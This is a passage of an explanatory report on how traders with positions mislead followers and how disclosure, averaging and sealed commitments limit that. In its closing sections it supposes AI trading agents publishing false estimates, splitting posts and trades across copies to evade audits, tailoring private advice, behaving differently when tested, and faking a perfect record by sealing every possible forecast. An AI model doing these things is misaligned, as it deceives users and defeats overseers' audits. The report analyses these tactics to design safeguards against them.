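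After the launch, net order flow on the large crypto exchange Binance jumped by about 50% in the last ten seconds of each window. The jump was 3.9 times as large when the bet was nearly even. About a quarter of the resulting price movement reversed within ten seconds, which would not normally happen if the orders were based on real news. Dai and colleagues classed the 10% of windows with the most unusual late order flow as manipulated. In those windows, a side with at least a 90% chance of winning lost 34% of the time when the late orders went against it, compared with 1% in normal windows.

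Dai and colleagues identified 821 of about 243,000 accounts as likely manipulators and estimated that these made $8.2 million in the manipulated windows over two months. Retail traders lost $7.6 million. These figures are less certain than the order-flow evidence because the accounts were selected by their profits, so the list probably includes some lucky traders. Hedging is an unlikely explanation for the late orders, since a contract that is nearly certain to pay leaves almost nothing to hedge.

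In August Polymarket began settling the contract on an average price, which from August 14 covered the last 60 seconds. A push in the final ten seconds now moves the settlement price only a sixth as far. After the change, the signs of manipulation largely disappeared. The late surge in Binance orders faded, and 921 accounts selected for high profits, which had made $7.4 million in the 79 days before the change, made only $8,000 in the 79 days after. Accounts selected this way would usually do worse later anyway, but hardly by that much.

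Polymarket reduced how much a trader's actions could move the result, without changing traders' stakes or needing to know who held what or why. Late order flow rose by only about 7% in its fifteen-minute contracts, which had the same settlement rule as the original five-minute ones, probably because ten seconds of buying rarely decides the result over a longer window. *Evidence Markets* (2026) applies a similar idea to markets that traders help to resolve by submitting evidence. Its design limits how much any trader can change the chance of a given result by choosing which evidence to submit.

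The agent at the start of this section, which bought 5,000 shares just before the close, would also find an average harder to move. If the forecast were about the day's average price, buying at the last minute would barely move it. The agent could still buy in the morning and hold the shares until the close, but it would then risk the price falling during the day.

### The case for a stake

On the other hand, a good argument for giving a forecaster a stake in the outcome is that it then loses money when it is wrong. Suppose an agent says a stock is worth $12, but it turns out to be worth $10. The agent loses nothing if it owns no shares, but loses $2,000 if it bought 20,000 shares before advising its followers.

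Some of the mechanisms rely on the adviser and the principal having aligned interests. Boutilier recommends consulting experts whose interests match the principal's, because they need no compensation. In one version of Wang and Pfeiffer's mechanism, the principal gives one adviser a share of her profit in exchange for honest evidence. In the formula, a position with $B = K$ has the same effect as the bonus that prevented sabotage. But the agent has to hold its stake until the truth is known, because a position it sells to its followers the same afternoon gives it no reason to be right.

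Zillow, the US property website, is a useful test because it published forecasts for years before it risked much money on them. Since 2006 it has offered free estimates of home values, called Zestimates. On February 25, 2021, Zillow (2021) announced that the Zestimate would be its opening cash offer for some homes in more than 20 cities, and described this as "standing behind" its valuations. The offers covered more than 500,000 properties and were subject to an inspection, according to Claims Journal (2021). Zillow planned to make light repairs and resell the homes.

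A little over eight months later, on November 2, Zillow (2021) said it would close the buying business and cut about a quarter of its staff. Michigan Public (2021) reported that Zillow had bought 9,680 homes in the third quarter and sold only 3,032. Zillow wrote down the value of its homes by about $304 million because it had paid more than it now expected to get for them. The segment that bought and sold homes lost $422 million before tax that quarter and, according to Zillow's full-year results, $881 million in 2021 as a whole.

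Zillow reported a median error of only 1.9% for its Zestimate, but that figure was for homes already on the market, and many owners sold to Zillow to avoid listing. Buying homes also meant that Zillow could lose money on overestimates, which it had not risked by publishing them. Suppose two homes are each worth $300,000, and Zillow offers its estimates of $294,000 and $306,000. The errors average zero, but an owner who knows what her home is worth accepts only the higher offer, so Zillow overpays by $6,000 on every home it buys.

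The losses don't show clearly how good the forecasts were, because Zillow's offers were not always its best estimates. In the Western District of Washington case *Jaeger v. Zillow* (2024), shareholders allege that the company had fallen behind competitors and launched "Project Ketchup", which adjusted its offers to buy homes faster. If so, the company's wish to grow distorted its prices even though it was spending its own money. Its chief executive, Rich Barton, blamed the unpredictability of home prices. Zillow also said the business would need too much capital, according to ZDNet's *Zillow says difficulty of forecasting, huge capital need felled home buying business*. The write-down may also have been too pessimistic, since Zillow (2022) told shareholders in February that the remaining homes were selling faster and on better terms than projected.

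Having its own money at stake made Zillow stop making offers, but only once the losses were too large to ignore. Years of publishing free estimates would not have done that. The stake did not make the offers reliable beforehand.

Zillow also couldn't make its forecasts come true by buying homes. Thousands of purchases might nudge prices up in a few neighbourhoods, but the company still had to sell the homes, and it could hardly keep prices up across two dozen cities until it did. The Polymarket traders only had to move Bitcoin's price for a few seconds. Requiring an agent to hold a stake is therefore more likely to improve its forecasts about a large, heavily traded company than about an obscure token, where the agent may find it easier to push the price up by buying more than to forecast it accurately.

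## How does holding a position change what an informed trader says?

In the 20,000-share example, the agent always published its real estimate of $12, and only the order of its trade and advice varied. But a trader with a position also chooses what to say. He can publish a false number, leave out half the evidence, or say "buy" when he could have said "$10.40". Economists have mostly studied these choices with mathematical models, because outsiders rarely learn what a trader believed when he spoke. The models make different assumptions about what keeps the trader from lying, and most of their results depend on those assumptions.

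### Reputation when honest forecasts are often wrong

*Using Privileged Information to Manipulate Markets* (Bénabou and Laroque, 1992) studies an insider who repeatedly makes announcements. In each round, he gets a private signal about an asset, which is informative but sometimes wrong. He makes an announcement, the price responds, and he trades on any mispricing. The public then learns how the asset performed and decides how much to trust him next time. Some insiders always report what they believe, while opportunists sometimes announce the opposite.

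Suppose honest forecasts are right 70% of the time, and an opportunist with equally good information lies in one forecast out of four. His forecasts are then right 60% of the time. An investor who is 80% sure that a forecaster is honest should still be 75% sure after one wrong forecast. If honest forecasts were never wrong, one wrong forecast would be enough to identify an opportunist. If the forecaster is an opportunist, it takes about 190 forecasts, on average, for her confidence to fall to 5%, which is 16 years of a monthly newsletter. An opportunist who lied less whenever her confidence was low could avoid detection for longer.

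Reputation limits an informed trader who lies, because each wrong forecast makes his next lie move the price less. But Bénabou and Laroque conclude that he can manipulate prices repeatedly without the public ever fully finding him out. They think restrictions on insiders' trading may be necessary where nobody can easily check whether an announcement was truthful.

Their result relies on the public believing that some insiders are honest by nature. Gelsomini's *Public Disclosure by ‘Small’ Traders* drops that assumption. In its model, every trader is out for profit, and the market ignores anyone whose recent announcements pushed a price the wrong way. A trader who cares little about future profits would always mislead, so nobody listens to him. A trader who cares enough about them tells the truth when he has information, but when he has none he may bluff by trading at random, making an announcement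 as if he knew something, and then reversing the trade. Traders who rarely have information are the most likely to bluff. A chief executive has more to lose from being ignored, because he will probably have real news to trade on again soon.

### Tips that are true but vague

A trader can also profit from followers without saying anything false. Van Bommel (2003), in *Rumors*, considers an informed investor who has too little money to exploit what she knows. She buys what she can, then spreads an imprecise rumour. Her followers buy and pass it on, and sometimes they push the price above what she knows the stock is worth. When they do, she sells.

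Suppose a $10 stock is equally likely to be worth anything from $8 to $12. An investor who knows its value buys shares at $10 and then gives a "buy" tip. The tip reveals only that the stock is worth more than $10, so the price should settle at $11, the average of the remaining possible values. If the stock is worth $10.40, she makes $0.40 a share by holding or $1 by selling at $11, and she can make another $0.60 a share by also selling short at $11. If the stock is worth $11.80, she holds it.

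Whenever the investor gives a tip, the stock is worth more than its price at the time. A scorecard of her "buy" calls would therefore be perfect, even though she sold to her own followers after some of them. In Van Bommel's model, the followers also gain on average, at the expense of people who trade for unrelated reasons, such as needing cash. The followers who do worst buy at $11 when the stock is worth $10.40, and the investor could have prevented their loss by publishing the $10.40 figure.

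Gelsomini (2024), in *On the Profitability of Rumors*, reworks this model and finds that it overstates the rumourmonger's profits. If only one rumour in ten comes from someone who knows the value, a "buy" rumour should raise the price by $0.10 instead of $1. Trading costs above about 6.7 cents a share then make the scheme unprofitable, whatever the stock is worth. The scheme also fails if the stock's possible values lie close together. If they fall into two distant clusters, as they might for a company awaiting drug trial results, it fails because the price has almost no room to overshoot. Gelsomini suggests that the large amount of unreliable material online has made the scheme harder to carry out.

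How soon a trader must sell may also affect whether he tells the truth. HEC Paris' *Why Investors Trade on Unverified Rumors* (2025) summarises research by Daniel Schmidt, who argues that unverifiable rumours can be credible when short-term investors spread them. An investor who has to sell next week wants the price to reflect what she knows before then. One who can wait years will get the full value anyway, and may prefer to spread a false rumour that lets her buy at a lower price. In Schmidt's data, takeover rumours were more likely to lead to real bids when short-term investors dominated the target's ownership. This fits the theory, though it doesn't identify who spread the rumours. A short horizon doesn't guarantee honesty, since Andrew Left sold his Nvidia position within two hours.

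### Mixing facts with holdings

Fund managers often discuss their investments in newspapers, although most theories of trading imply that they should keep quiet. Pasquariello and Wang (2019), in *Speculation with Information Disclosure*, explain this by assuming that the trader cares about today's price as well as her eventual profit. A fund manager's pay may depend on the fund's current value, for instance, and a short seller may have to close her position if the price rises too far. The trader maximises

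$$W = \gamma\, e\,(P_1 - P_0) + (1-\gamma)\, x\,(v - P_1)$$

Here $e$ is her existing holding, $x$ is the amount she now trades, $v$ is the asset's value, and $P_0$ and $P_1$ are the prices before and after that trade. The weight $\gamma$ measures how much she cares about the short term.

She first commits to a way of speaking. Then she learns $v$ and $e$, which nobody else can see, and makes a public statement that blends them:

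$$s = \delta e + (1-\delta) v$$

After making her statement, the informed trader trades, and market makers set the price using both the statement and the flow of orders. The formula for her statement stands for something like an enthusiastic interview. Readers can't tell how much of the enthusiasm comes from good news about the company and how much from the size of her holding.

Suppose the market expects the stock to be worth $10, with a standard deviation of $1, and expects the trader to hold no shares, with a standard deviation of 10,000. Her statement gives equal weight to the stock's value and her holding, with 10,000 shares counting as much as $1 of value. If she holds 20,000 shares and the stock is worth $10, her statement raises the market's estimate to $11, and her holding gains $20,000 on paper before she trades. If she holds nothing and the stock is worth $12, she makes the same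 statement, and the estimate again rises to $11. The market's estimate is right on average, but its errors favour her when she holds a lot.

If a trader disclosed only her holding, the market's estimate of the company's value would not move, because her holding contains no news about the company. Adding random error to the facts wouldn't help her either, since the error would favour her only half the time. Pasquariello and Wang prove that if speaking is free, a trader with any short-term interest in the price can always find a blend of the facts and her holding that serves her better than silence. The blend also makes prices more informative and makes orders move them less, so other traders benefit too.

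All this depends on the trader committing to the blend before she learns $v$ and $e$. If she could change it afterward, she would have a strong incentive to exaggerate, and the market would have no reason to take her statement at face value. Pasquariello and Wang argue that reputation and securities law hold real fund managers to such a commitment. That is a generous assumption, given how long an opportunist can survive in Bénabou and Laroque's model.

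They searched 675,452 business articles published between 2005 and 2014 in the *Wall Street Journal*, the *Financial Times* and the *New York Times*, and counted 11,550 (1.7%) as public statements by mutual funds about particular companies. The published version, *Speculation with Information Disclosure* (2023), reports that funds spoke more often about their stocks when their managers had stronger short-term incentives, and that those stocks became easier to trade without moving the price.

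Both findings fit the theory, but neither shows that prices moved in the direction of the managers' positions. The search mostly looked for paragraphs that named both a fund company and a target company, so it could not separate facts from salesmanship, though the two are indistinguishable in the theory anyway. Journalists also choose whom to quote, and they may call a fund more often when its stocks are in the news.

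### Publishing half the evidence

In *A Theory of Investors' Disclosure*, Gao and Lu (2024) model an investor who cannot lie, because he can publish only evidence that readers can verify, but who can leave some of it out. He first finds a warning sign and may then find evidence that explains it. In their fictional example, receipts from a coffee chain show fewer items per order. That is bad news if regular customers are buying less, and good news if the chain is attracting new customers who place small orders. The investor buys or sells short, decides what to publish, and closes his position once the price has reacted.

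He always publishes the warning sign, because if he stays silent the price doesn't move and he earns nothing. He adds the explanation only if the two together would move the price further than the warning sign alone. The table shows his gain per share if the stock trades at $10 and the warning sign alone would take it to $8. It assumes that nobody else reveals the truth before he closes his position.

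| What the stock is worth | Gain from publishing everything | Gain from the warning sign alone | What he does |
|---|---|---|---|
| $6 | $4, selling short | $2, selling short | Sells short and publishes everything |
| $9 | $1, selling short | $2, selling short | Sells short and withholds the explanation |
| $11 | $1, buying | $2, selling short | Sells short and withholds the explanation |
| $13 | $3, buying | $2, selling short | Buys and publishes everything |

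At $11, he knows the stock is underpriced and makes money by driving it down with a report in which every word is true. Gao and Lu call such a report misleading because it moves the price in the opposite direction from his information. Readers in this model are fully rational and suspect he may be withholding something, but they can't tell whether he ever found the explanation.

Gao and Lu find the same results whether or not he discloses his position, because readers can already infer from a bare warning that he has sold short. In Pasquariello and Wang's model, by contrast, a reader who knew the trader's holding could subtract it from her statement and work out what the stock was worth. Disclosing a position helps when readers can't guess it, but it doesn't reveal evidence that the speaker has left out.

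A chance that someone else will reveal the truth discourages misleading reports. If the stock is worth $11 and the warning sign alone still moves the price to $8, a chance above one in three makes full disclosure more profitable. Giving the target company a better chance to answer has a less certain effect. When readers expect a company to offer a good explanation if one exists, they take its silence as an admission, so a warning alone moves the price further. Gao and Lu cite earlier research in which 31% of companies responded to activist short sellers' reports, but only 12% provided additional information.

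Readers also react less to an unexplained warning when the investigator is more competent. He has probably looked for an explanation, so its absence is suspicious.

### Talking an asset down while buying it

In September 2026, Alzahrani (2026), in *Say, Echo, Do*, put outright lying back into the model and gave it a price. An institution knows that an asset is worth $v$ more than its current price. It publishes a report $m$ and buys $x$ units at the price that results, which has changed by $\varphi m + \lambda x$. The crowd's credulity $\varphi$ is the amount by which each unit of the report moves the price, and $\lambda$ is price impact. Misreporting costs the institution $\tfrac{k}{2}(m-v)^2$ in legal and reputational damage, so it maximises

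$$x\,(v - \varphi m - \lambda x) - \tfrac{k}{2}(m-v)^2$$

The table compares four possible reports, each paired with the trader's best purchase given that report. It assumes credulity of 0.5, price impact of 1, a lying cost $k$ of 0.2, and an asset worth 3 above its price. Prices are relative to the starting price.

| Report | Units bought | Price afterwards | Trading profit | Cost of lying | Net gain |
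|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +3 (honest) | 0.75 | +2.25 | 0.56 | 0 | 0.56 |
| 0 | 1.5 | +1.5 | 2.25 | 0.90 | 1.35 |
| −2 | 2 | +1 | 4.00 | 2.50 | 1.50 |
| −4 | 2.5 | +0.5 | 6.25 | 4.90 | 1.35 |

The institution does best by reporting −2, as if the asset were overpriced, and buying 2 units. Its report lowers the price by 1 and its purchases raise it by 2, so the price ends 1 above where it started and 2 below the asset's true value. Lowering the report further would save the institution money at a rate of 0.5 per unit bought, or 1 in total. But the report is already 5 below the true value, and at that distance the cost of lying rises at a rate of 0.2 × 5 = 1, which cancels the saving.

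Alzahrani calls this a false alarm. It is the best strategy only when

$$\varphi^2 < 2\lambda k < \varphi$$

In the example, these three numbers are 0.25, 0.4 and 0.5. If the lying cost rises from 0.2 to 0.3, the institution reports about +0.9, which understates the asset but has the correct sign. If the cost falls to 0.125 or less, the formula has no sensible solution, because a bigger lie with a bigger trade is always more profitable. If the crowd overreacts, with credulity above 1, the institution exaggerates good news and sells, which is the opposite of a false alarm.

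Repeated coverage can lead an institution to falsely report bad news about an asset it would otherwise only have understated. Suppose a report has a credulity of 0.3 by itself, but 40% of all coverage merely repeats earlier articles. In Alzahrani's model, this raises the effective credulity to 0.3/(1 − 0.4), or 0.5, the value in the example where the institution reports bad news.

Readers may keep being misled even if they learn from experience. Suppose they regularly re-estimate how much to trust the institution, and price impact times lying cost is 0.9. Their trust can then alternate between 0.6 and 1.2 indefinitely. When it is 0.6, the institution reports 2.5 for an asset worth 3. Readers notice the understatement and start scaling its reports up, so next time it reports 5 for an asset of the same value and sells to them. Readers settle on the truth only if the product is above 1, which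 requires either lying or large trades to be expensive enough.

### Comparing words with trades

The model leads to a test that doesn't require knowing the institution's motives. Whatever the institution says, its most profitable purchase leaves the asset underpriced by $\lambda x$. In the example, this is 1 × 2 = 2, the gap between the value of 3 and the final price of 1. The direction of the trade therefore shows which way the price still has to move, even when the report suggests the opposite.

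If $r$ is the later return and the public receives the report as $\tilde m$, with random noise of variance $\sigma_\varepsilon^2$, then

$$\mathrm{Cov}(r, \tilde m) = \lambda\,\mathrm{Cov}(x, \tilde m) - \varphi\,\sigma_\varepsilon^2$$

If an institution's words and trades tend to move in opposite directions, the first term on the right is negative, and so is the whole expression. Favorable words then predict poor returns, and a reader should discount them or even bet against them. Agreement between words and trades is weaker evidence, because the crowd also reacts to the noise in a report. Following the words is profitable only if the agreement is strong enough to outweigh that reaction.

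The evidence for this test comes from Alzahrani's simulations of 29 markets, in which some institutions were honest and others understated, exaggerated or raised false alarms. Given one false alarm and one other event, the correlation between an institution's past words and trades ranked the two correctly about 90% of the time. The correlation also correctly showed whether to follow or discount an institution's words 85% of the time after five past events and 96% of the time after 40.

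The simulated markets follow the same equations as the theory and are far more predictable than real ones, so these figures show only that the test can work when the theory holds. The simulated institutions also trade during the ten days before they speak, whereas in the formula they buy after their report has lowered the price. An institution that had finished buying would gain nothing from lowering the price. Once Alzahrani accounted for the tone of the repeated coverage, an institution's own words no longer helped predict returns.

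Real positions are also harder to observe. Institutions disclose them late, if at all, and a bank's analysts may criticise a stock while another department buys it for a client. Alzahrani stresses that a mismatch between words and trades does not prove deception.

### From human traders to an AI agent

None of these papers models an AI agent with followers, so applying their results to one is an inference. Unlike a human trader, an agent may have many copies, a complete log and a single reputation with millions of users.

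The agent's log probably matters most. Bénabou and Laroque's opportunist stays credible because the public sees only his forecasts and the outcomes. If an agent's log records that it estimated $12 and published $8, an auditor can detect the misreport from one entry instead of 190 forecasts. The log could also reveal the $10.40 estimate behind a vague "buy", or the explanation left out of a warning about a coffee chain, even though neither statement was false. But this works only if the recorded estimate is the one the agent traded on, and if someone other than the deployer can read the log.

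An auditor could give two copies of an AI agent the same evidence, tell one of them that it holds the stock, and compare what they write. Repeating this many times would measure how much the position changes the advice, and the auditor would not need to know what the stock is worth. Nobody can run this experiment on a fund manager, who cannot be copied. The result would be less reliable if the agent could tell that it was being tested.

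However, comparing an agent's words with its trades is harder when the agent has copies. One copy could write the posts while another bought the shares, and neither copy's log would contain a contradiction. The comparison would have to cover all the deployer's accounts, and perhaps those of favoured customers. The models also all assume that everyone hears the same statement. In private conversations, an agent could tell likely sellers that a stock is weak and likely buyers that it is strong, so that its words look neutral on average.

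A shared reputation could expose dishonesty faster. A million users can collect 190 forecasts almost immediately, but they would need outcomes for many different stocks, because a million answers about Ford are one forecast repeated. Someone would also have to pool the answers. If someone did, the deployer would have far more future business to lose than a newsletter writer does, which favours honesty in Gelsomini's model of repeated announcements. But the profit from a single lie also grows with the audience, and a deployer about to replace a model may not care much about that model's reputation.

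Gao and Lu's result on competence suggests that readers should be suspicious when an agent known for thorough research publishes a warning without an explanation. The readers they model are rational enough to ask what is missing. Many real users might instead assume that such an agent would have mentioned anything important.

Alzahrani's penalty for lying, $k$, is harder to carry over to an AI agent. For an institution, it stands for lawsuits and lost trust, which the people deciding what to publish have reason to fear. An agent's training may include no equivalent. If the deployer rewards the agent only for trading profit, $k$ is effectively zero in the agent's decisions, even if the deployer's executives could go to prison for what it publishes. If $k$ is zero and the audience is at all credulous, the model has no limit on how large a lie is worth telling.

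## What happens if trades or forecasts must be revealed first?

In the models of lies and half-truths, the trader chose what to reveal and when. A rule could remove some of that choice by requiring a deployer to report each of its agent's trades soon afterwards, announce each trade beforehand, or seal a forecast before trading and open it on a fixed date. The agent could still buy before its followers under a reporting or sealing rule, but announcing a trade beforehand would give followers a chance to buy first.

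### Reporting a trade afterwards

Executives of US public companies must report trades in their own company's shares within two business days. Members of Congress have up to 45 days, according to ABC News' *House Republicans look to extend stock trading restrictions to president, SCOTUS* (2026).

*Public Disclosure and Dissimulation of Insider Trades* (Huddart, Hughes and Levine, 2001) works out how an insider trades when he must publish every trade. He knows what a stock is worth. Other people trade it for unrelated reasons, such as needing cash, and market makers set the price after seeing only the total of all orders. Without reports, the insider could hide among the other orders and buy a little at a time, but market makers now learn from his reports after each round exactly how much he bought.

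If the insider's purchases followed a fixed formula, the first report of his trades would reveal everything he knew. But if the market makers trusted the formula, he could buy the amount that signals a false value and then trade as much as he liked at the wrong price, so he would have reason to abandon any fixed formula. He instead adds a random number of shares to his order in every round except the last, a practice Huddart and colleagues call dissimulation.

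The two-round model in *Inside Trading, Public Disclosure and Imperfect Competition* (Gong and Liu, 2011) illustrates this. Suppose the market expects a stock to be worth $10, with a standard deviation of $1, and other people's net orders have a standard deviation of 10,000 shares in each round. In the first round, the insider orders 7,071 shares for every dollar by which the stock is underpriced, then adds or subtracts a random amount with a standard deviation of 7,071 shares. The table shows his expected profits if the stock is worth $12, rounded to the nearest $100.

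| First purchase | Market's estimate after the report | First-round profit | Second-round profit | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $10.00 | $0 | $28,300 | $28,300 |
| 7,071 shares | $10.50 | $12,400 | $15,900 | $28,300 |
| 14,142 shares | $11.00 | $21,200 | $7,100 | $28,300 |
| 21,213 shares | $11.50 | $26,500 | $1,800 | $28,300 |

A larger first purchase earns more right away but reveals more to the market, and the two effects cancel exactly. The insider therefore loses nothing by choosing the size of that purchase at random.

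People who copy reported trades can easily make the wrong trade. If the stock is worth $10.50, the insider sells in the first round about 31% of the time, even though he knows it is underpriced. With ten rounds instead of two, the random part of his first order accounts for 90% of its variance. An AI agent could randomise its orders in the same way, and more reliably than a person.

Reports still reduce the insider's profit. When he can trade many times, they halve it, leaving him with what he would make if he could trade only once. They also halve the price impact of each order and the losses of people trading for unrelated reasons. The price also becomes accurate sooner. In the two-round example, the first report removes half of the market's uncertainty about the stock (measured by variance), compared with only 31% after the first round of trading without a report.

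These results assume that market makers compete so hard that they earn nothing. Kim and Choi (2026), in *Mandatory Disclosure in Oligopolistic Market Making*, drop that assumption and find that reports help more when there are few market makers. With only three, reports cut price impact by 57% and the insider's profit by 71%, compared with 50% for both when market makers earn nothing. The market makers' profits fall too.

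Kim and Choi test this on 4,046 US stocks in 2002, when the Sarbanes–Oxley Act introduced the two-day deadline for executives. They measure the bid-ask spread, the gap between the prices at which dealers will buy and sell. For stocks with fewer active market makers, the spread narrowed relative to other stocks. This doesn't show that the whole market benefited, since the average spread was 2.50% both before and after. The Act also changed much else about corporate reporting that year. But if the result holds, reports would be most useful for thinly traded stocks, where an agent can move the price most easily.

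Gong and Liu study competition among insiders who know the same thing, as two deployers might if their agents ran on the same model and read the same news. In their two-round example with two insiders, the first set of reports removes 90% of the market's uncertainty, and the insiders together earn about 16% less than one would alone.

None of this lowers the price followers pay in the 20,000-share example, because the report appears after the agent has bought at $10.10. A report could also hurt them. If people buy whatever a successful agent reports buying, its report works as a recommendation, and the agent can sell to them.

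### Announcing a trade beforehand

Fried (1998), in *Reducing the Profitability of Corporate Insider Trading Through Pretrading Disclosure*, proposed that corporate insiders announce their intended trades shortly before sending orders to their brokers. He calculated that insiders were making almost $5 billion a year from inside information. If an executive had to announce that she planned to sell a large block of shares, investors would suspect bad news and the price would fall before she sold, so she would gain less from what she knew. Fried thought this would let the government drop some of its other restrictions on insiders.

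Fried renewed the proposal after the 2002 reform, arguing in *Advance Disclosure of Managers' Stock Trades* (2006) that executives were still making billions by timing their sales. Insiders could also get around a rule that covered only their personal trades. Fried (2024) points out that they can profit when the company buys and sells its own shares at favourable prices, since insiders who own 10% of the company capture about $1 of every $10 it makes. A duty to disclose an AI agent's trades in advance would have the same gap unless it also covered the deployer's other accounts and affiliates.

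On July 22, 2026, the House voted 232 to 198 for a bill that would ban members of Congress from buying individual stocks and require them to give public notice before selling, according to Ripon Advance's *Steil, Nunn, Bice help House advance Stop Insider Trading Act to Senate* (2026). As of December 4, House Republicans planned to vote the following week on a version that also covers the president and the Supreme Court. ABC News reports that this version would require at least seven days' notice before a sale.

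Since 2017, China has required executives and large shareholders who plan to sell on the exchange to announce it 15 trading days before the first sale. Ye, Zeng and Zhang (2025), in *Sell-by-plan mandate and opportunistic insider selling*, found that the mandate reduced opportunistic selling, but that many insiders got around it by announcing their plans before bad news came out. This happened mostly in companies with weak governance, and investors could not tell which plans were opportunistic when insiders announced them. Fried's argument depends on investors being able to infer something from an announcement, and they can infer less when many insiders sell for ordinary reasons.

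Few traders with valuable information would announce their trades voluntarily. Henderson, Jagolinzer and Muller (2008) infer from earlier theory that insiders gain no strategic advantage by doing so, but add that it may reduce the risk of a lawsuit. A deployer might reasonably weigh the same considerations.

### Announcing a trade that carries no news

Some traders announce their orders in advance to show that they have no inside information. Economists call this sunshine trading. A market maker who receives a large anonymous buy order raises the price in case the buyer knows something he doesn't. He has less reason to if he knows that the order comes from, say, a fund that must buy on a fixed date. The announcement also gives potential sellers time to arrive. Other traders don't necessarily benefit, because once traders without inside information have announced their orders, the remaining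 anonymous ones look more suspicious.

Others may trade ahead of an announced order. *Predatory Trading* (Brunnermeier and Pedersen, 2005) shows that when one trader has to sell, others sell too and buy back afterwards. This pushes the price down further, so the trader who had to sell gets less.

Funds that track the price of oil give some evidence on which effect is stronger. They hold contracts for future delivery and must regularly sell the ones about to expire and buy later ones. Bessembinder, Carrion and colleagues note in *Predatory or Sunshine Trading* (2012) that the funds announce these large trades in advance. When they studied one large fund in *Liquidity, resiliency and market quality around predictable trades* (2016), they found narrower spreads on its trading days, more accounts offering to take the other side, and no systematic predatory trading. In a working-paper version,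 Bessembinder and colleagues estimate that executing the trades still cost about 3% a year, because there was so much to trade.

An oil fund's order contains no information about the future price of oil, and many traders stand ready to fill it. But if an agent is buying a small company's stock because it thinks the shares are worth $12, announcing the trade first reveals valuable information, and few people may be willing to sell.

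### Reversing the order in the 20,000-share example

Suppose the agent publishes its $12 estimate at noon and announces that it will buy 20,000 shares at three o'clock. If its followers buy their 100,000 shares before then, they keep the $20,000 that the agent would have gained by buying first.

But the announcement is public, so a stranger with fast software can also read it at noon. Suppose the stranger buys 20,000 shares before any follower does, raising the price from $10.00 to $10.20. The followers' purchases then raise it to $11.20, and the agent's raise it to $11.40. The stranger then sells, lowering the price to $11.20. The table shows each side's profit if the stock is worth $12.

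| Order of events | Agent | Followers | Fast stranger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent buys, then advises | $38,000 | $130,000 | None |
| Agent announces, followers buy, agent buys | $18,000 | $150,000 | None |
| Agent announces, stranger buys, followers buy, agent buys, stranger sells | $14,000 | $130,000 | $24,000 |

With the fast stranger in the market, the followers pay $10.70 a share, as they did when the agent bought first. The duty still costs the agent $24,000, but all of it goes to the stranger, who did no research and gave no advice. The stranger would make the same profit if the stock were worth only $10. To protect users whose orders it handles, a deployer could pool those orders before the announcement, but this would not help people who read the agent's posts and place their own orders.

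Notice of a sale protects followers better than notice of a purchase. In the scalping case, the agent has bought at $10.10, its followers have raised the price to $11.20, and it wants to sell all 20,000 shares. If it must announce the sale first and the followers all sell before it does, they receive an average of $10.70, which is what they paid. The agent then sells at an average of $10.10, which is what it paid, so it makes no profit instead of $20,000.

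More generally, if followers bought $F$ shares and sell $s$ of them before the agent sells its $a$ shares, the agent's profit is

$$\lambda a\,(F - s)$$

where $\lambda$ is the price impact per share. If only half the followers react in time, the agent still makes $10,000. The followers who don't react are also worse off than those who do, so the notice has to last long enough for ordinary people to see it. Seven days probably would, while a few seconds would mostly serve other software.

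### The effect on research and risk

An agent that must announce its purchases in advance gives away its research before it can profit from that research. *Hedge fund skill* argues that if fund managers have to reveal their holdings promptly, other investors can copy their strategies without paying for the research, so some delay is desirable. Investors including Warren Buffett have raised such concerns with the SEC.

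Theorists disagree about whether advance disclosure makes prices more accurate. Lenkey (2014), in *Advance Disclosure of Insider Trading*, finds that an insider who must announce her trades first doesn't know what price she will get, so she trades less on her information. Outsiders lose less to her, and both sides tend to be better off, but prices become less accurate. Deng, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Disclosing and Cooling-Off*, find that announcements make prices more accurate. They attribute the difference to their assumption that some outside investors have information of their own. Market makers can infer that information more easily once they know the size of the insider's order. This assumption suits a large company that many analysts follow. Lenkey assumes that outsiders know less than the insider and do no separate research, which may be closer to the truth for an obscure token.

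More accurate prices don't necessarily make people better off. Deng and colleagues show that when an insider wants to sell mainly to reduce her risk, announcing the sale can hurt everyone who invests. For example, an executive with most of her wealth in her company's shares may want to sell some before a drug trial reports. If the announcement helps the market predict the result, the price moves before she sells, and she suffers the loss she wanted to avoid. Other people trying to reduce their risk have the same problem, and informed speculators lose because they can no longer hide their orders among the insider's.

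This matters more for an agent that manages a customer's savings than for one that trades purely for profit, since the customer may need to sell for reasons unrelated to the stock.

### Sealing a forecast

A sealed commitment lets the agent keep its forecast secret while it trades and prove afterwards what the forecast was. A typical procedure has seven steps.

1. **Forecast.** The agent writes a statement that anyone will be able to check, such as a 70% chance that a named share will close at $12 or more on June 30, 2027.
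2. **Random number.** It adds a long random number to the statement. Without one, a curious outsider could try every whole percentage from 0 to 100 and see which fits the published code in the next step.
3. **Hash.** It puts the statement and the number through a hash function, a public formula that turns any text into a short code. The widely used SHA-256 function produces 64 characters. Changing 70% to 71% produces a completely different code.
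4. **Timestamp.** It sends the code to an independent register, which publishes the code and the time it arrived.
5. **Trade.** It buys its 20,000 shares. Nobody can copy the forecast, because the code reveals nothing about it.
6. **Opening.** On the agreed date, the agent publishes the statement and the random number.
7. **Check.** Anyone can put them through the same hash function and compare the result with the code in the register.

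The check works because nobody has a practical way to find two statements that produce the same SHA-256 code. With such a method, an agent could prepare a bullish forecast and a bearish one with the same code, then reveal whichever came true. Anthropic and OpenAI haven't said which algorithms their December 2026 findings affect, so a register that holds forecasts for years should probably record codes from two unrelated hash functions. An agent would then have to defeat both to cheat.

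### How to fake a perfect record

A timestamp proves that a commitment existed at a certain time, but not that it was the only one. Suppose an agent wants to look good at predicting whether each of ten stocks will rise this month. There are $2^{10}$, or 1,024, possible sets of answers. The agent seals all of them and, at the end of the month, opens only the correct one. Everyone can confirm that it made ten correct predictions in advance. The chance of guessing all ten correctly is 1 in 1,024, so the record looks like skill.

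A laptop can carry out this trick in seconds, since covering every combination of answers to twenty yes-or-no questions takes only 1,048,576 commitments. The resulting record is worthless even though the cryptography works correctly.

The fix is a register that numbers every commitment and requires the agent to open all of them. Readers would then see all 1,024 entries. One has ten correct answers, ten have nine, 45 have eight, and so on down to one with none. The average is five, as expected from coin tosses. Each new entry can also include the code of the previous one, so that nobody can later remove or insert an entry without changing all the codes that follow.

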